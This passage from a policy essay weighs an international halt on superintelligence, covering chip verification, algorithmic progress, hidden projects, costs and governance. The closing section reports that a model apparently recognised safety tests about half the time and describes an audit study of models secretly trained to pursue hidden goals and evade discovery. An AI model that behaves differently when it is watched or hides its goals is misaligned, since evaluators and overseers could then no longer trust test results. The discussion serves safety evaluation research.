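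This kind of inspection works best on material that a government has declared. Iraq passed the agency's inspections in the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites. In North Korea, inspectors did detect a problem, because the country's plutonium declaration did not match the agency's measurements. But North Korea refused a special inspection, and other governments could not agree on a response that worked. The country eventually left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

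Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and many people still consider the Non-Proliferation Treaty a success because they once feared there would be dozens. A halt on superintelligence would have to meet a higher standard, since one violation might cause a catastrophe.

### Chips can be counted and ideas cannot

Like nuclear material, AI chips are scarce, physical and hard to make. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only ASML supplies. Large data centres are also hard to hide because of their size and power demand. A commentary in The Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. The two governments could therefore control most of it through their own laws, though the remaining tenth would still include a great many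 chips.

Algorithms have none of these properties. A better training method can fit in an email or a person's memory, and a government cannot take it back once a researcher has published it. The United States has had this trouble with nuclear secrets. Its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

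Better algorithms would also weaken controls on chips. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of about three every year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, whereas physics largely fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs. At that rate, the number of operations would fall a hundredfold in 4.2 years. By the end of the halt in the example, a training run just under the legal limit could produce a model that would take 10^26 operations to train today. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, provided about two years' worth of savings by itself.

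For this reason, Scher and colleagues' draft restricts research as well as chips, although they say they dislike doing so. Inspectors would find the research ban the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new approach to AI without attracting attention.

### Secret projects

A government might also hide chips. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^24 operations in two years, so about 3,200 could perform 10^26 in one year. Those 3,200 chips would cost $100 million at 2025 prices, which many governments could afford. The draft's commentary says that intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips, but it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000.

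With present methods, a run of that size would not produce superintelligence. The run would be more worrying if the same government also had a secret team improving the algorithms. Such a project would need skilled staff, any of whom might report it, and the draft would offer them and their families asylum. It would also risk sanctions or an attack. These dangers might deter most governments, but probably not one that expected superintelligence to make it invulnerable. Scher and colleagues admit that world leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

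### What people would give up

Fist and Khan warn in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that slowing AI could delay new cures and abundant robotic labour. Existing models and specialised medical systems would remain legal under the draft, so a halt would not stop all progress, but it would postpone any benefits that require stronger general models.

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligent medicine would save 20 million lives a year. A delay of 4.2 years would result in 84 million more deaths, or about 1% of the world's population. Counting only people alive now, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about one percentage point. A 30-year halt would result in 600 million more deaths, so it would have to lower the risk by more than seven points. If research made no progress during the halt, these deaths would bring no reduction in risk.

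### Who would hold the power

The agreement would give the United States and China authority over a technology that everyone uses. Other countries could join, but they would get a vote on the council only if its members admitted them. Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips from members and might have their data centres bombed. The council would review each attack afterwards, but since it decides by consensus, either country could block a finding against itself.

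Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a successful company might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of lasting authoritarian rule or similar harm as medium under a halt and high under an American national project. They also say a halt is difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy".

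The reply is reasonable, but it compares a halt only with unrestrained development. Governments could also make a halt fairer, for example by giving countries outside the council a vote on inspections, or by requiring independent judges to approve an attack except in an emergency. Involving more people would slow decisions, but an agreement meant to last for decades probably needs the support of the countries that have to obey it.

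### Opposition in Washington

The United States opposes the idea. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. President Trump has also rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The draft cannot work without American support, because it gives the United States half the votes on its council and relies on American law to control most of the chips.

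Fear of China is a stronger reason to oppose a pause by the United States alone than a halt that also binds China. The American government would still object that the agreement gives up the country's technological lead, a drawback the agreement's drafters openly accept. In Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, Sacks objects that laboratories that want to slow down can do so themselves, and that their requests for government help amount to asking for protection from competitors. That may be fair criticism of some companies, but one company's restraint would not stop the others.

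Governments could prepare for a halt without agreeing to one. Barnett and Scher call the necessary laws, technology and institutions an "off switch", and argue that even people who doubt the danger should want the ability to stop. Fist and Khan recommend preparing the option to slow down through measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. For instance, a register of large chip clusters would also help the United States enforce its existing export controls. Fist and Khan note that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed the summer's open letter calling for international work on tools for slowing down. But an off switch takes time to build, and if Christiano's one-in-three estimate is roughly right, governments may need it before it is ready.

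### When the research would be finished

In *Aligned to whom?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments can ban superintelligence without agreeing whose values it should serve. Ending a ban would be harder, because someone would have to decide that the research had succeeded. The draft requires the council's consensus to amend the agreement, so the United States or China could prolong the halt indefinitely. Either could also lose patience and give notice to leave.

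The proposed conditions provide little guidance. "Consensus" among scientists could mean 60% or 95% of them, and a government could choose experts who would give the answer it wanted. Some supporters of a halt do not want it to end even if researchers solve alignment. Casper, who opposes research on aligning superintelligence, told Shapira that he supports a pause. If that research succeeded, he might see more reason to continue the pause.

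Tests cannot yet show that a system is safe either. If a system behaves safely in all of n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a failure. Even those would be weak evidence if the system recognised them as tests. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model recognised tests about half the time, and that the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether it was safe, but OpenAI still released it.

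Researchers could use a harder test, in which one team secretly trains a model to pursue a hidden goal and other teams try to discover it. Anthropic tried this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), and three of four teams succeeded. Repeated success on such models, including ones that try to avoid discovery, would be better evidence than good behaviour, but it would not prove that the same methods could find a goal that arose by accident in a much more capable system. Governments would do best to agree on the test and the pass mark before a halt begins, while no government knows which country's developers would benefit from lifting it.
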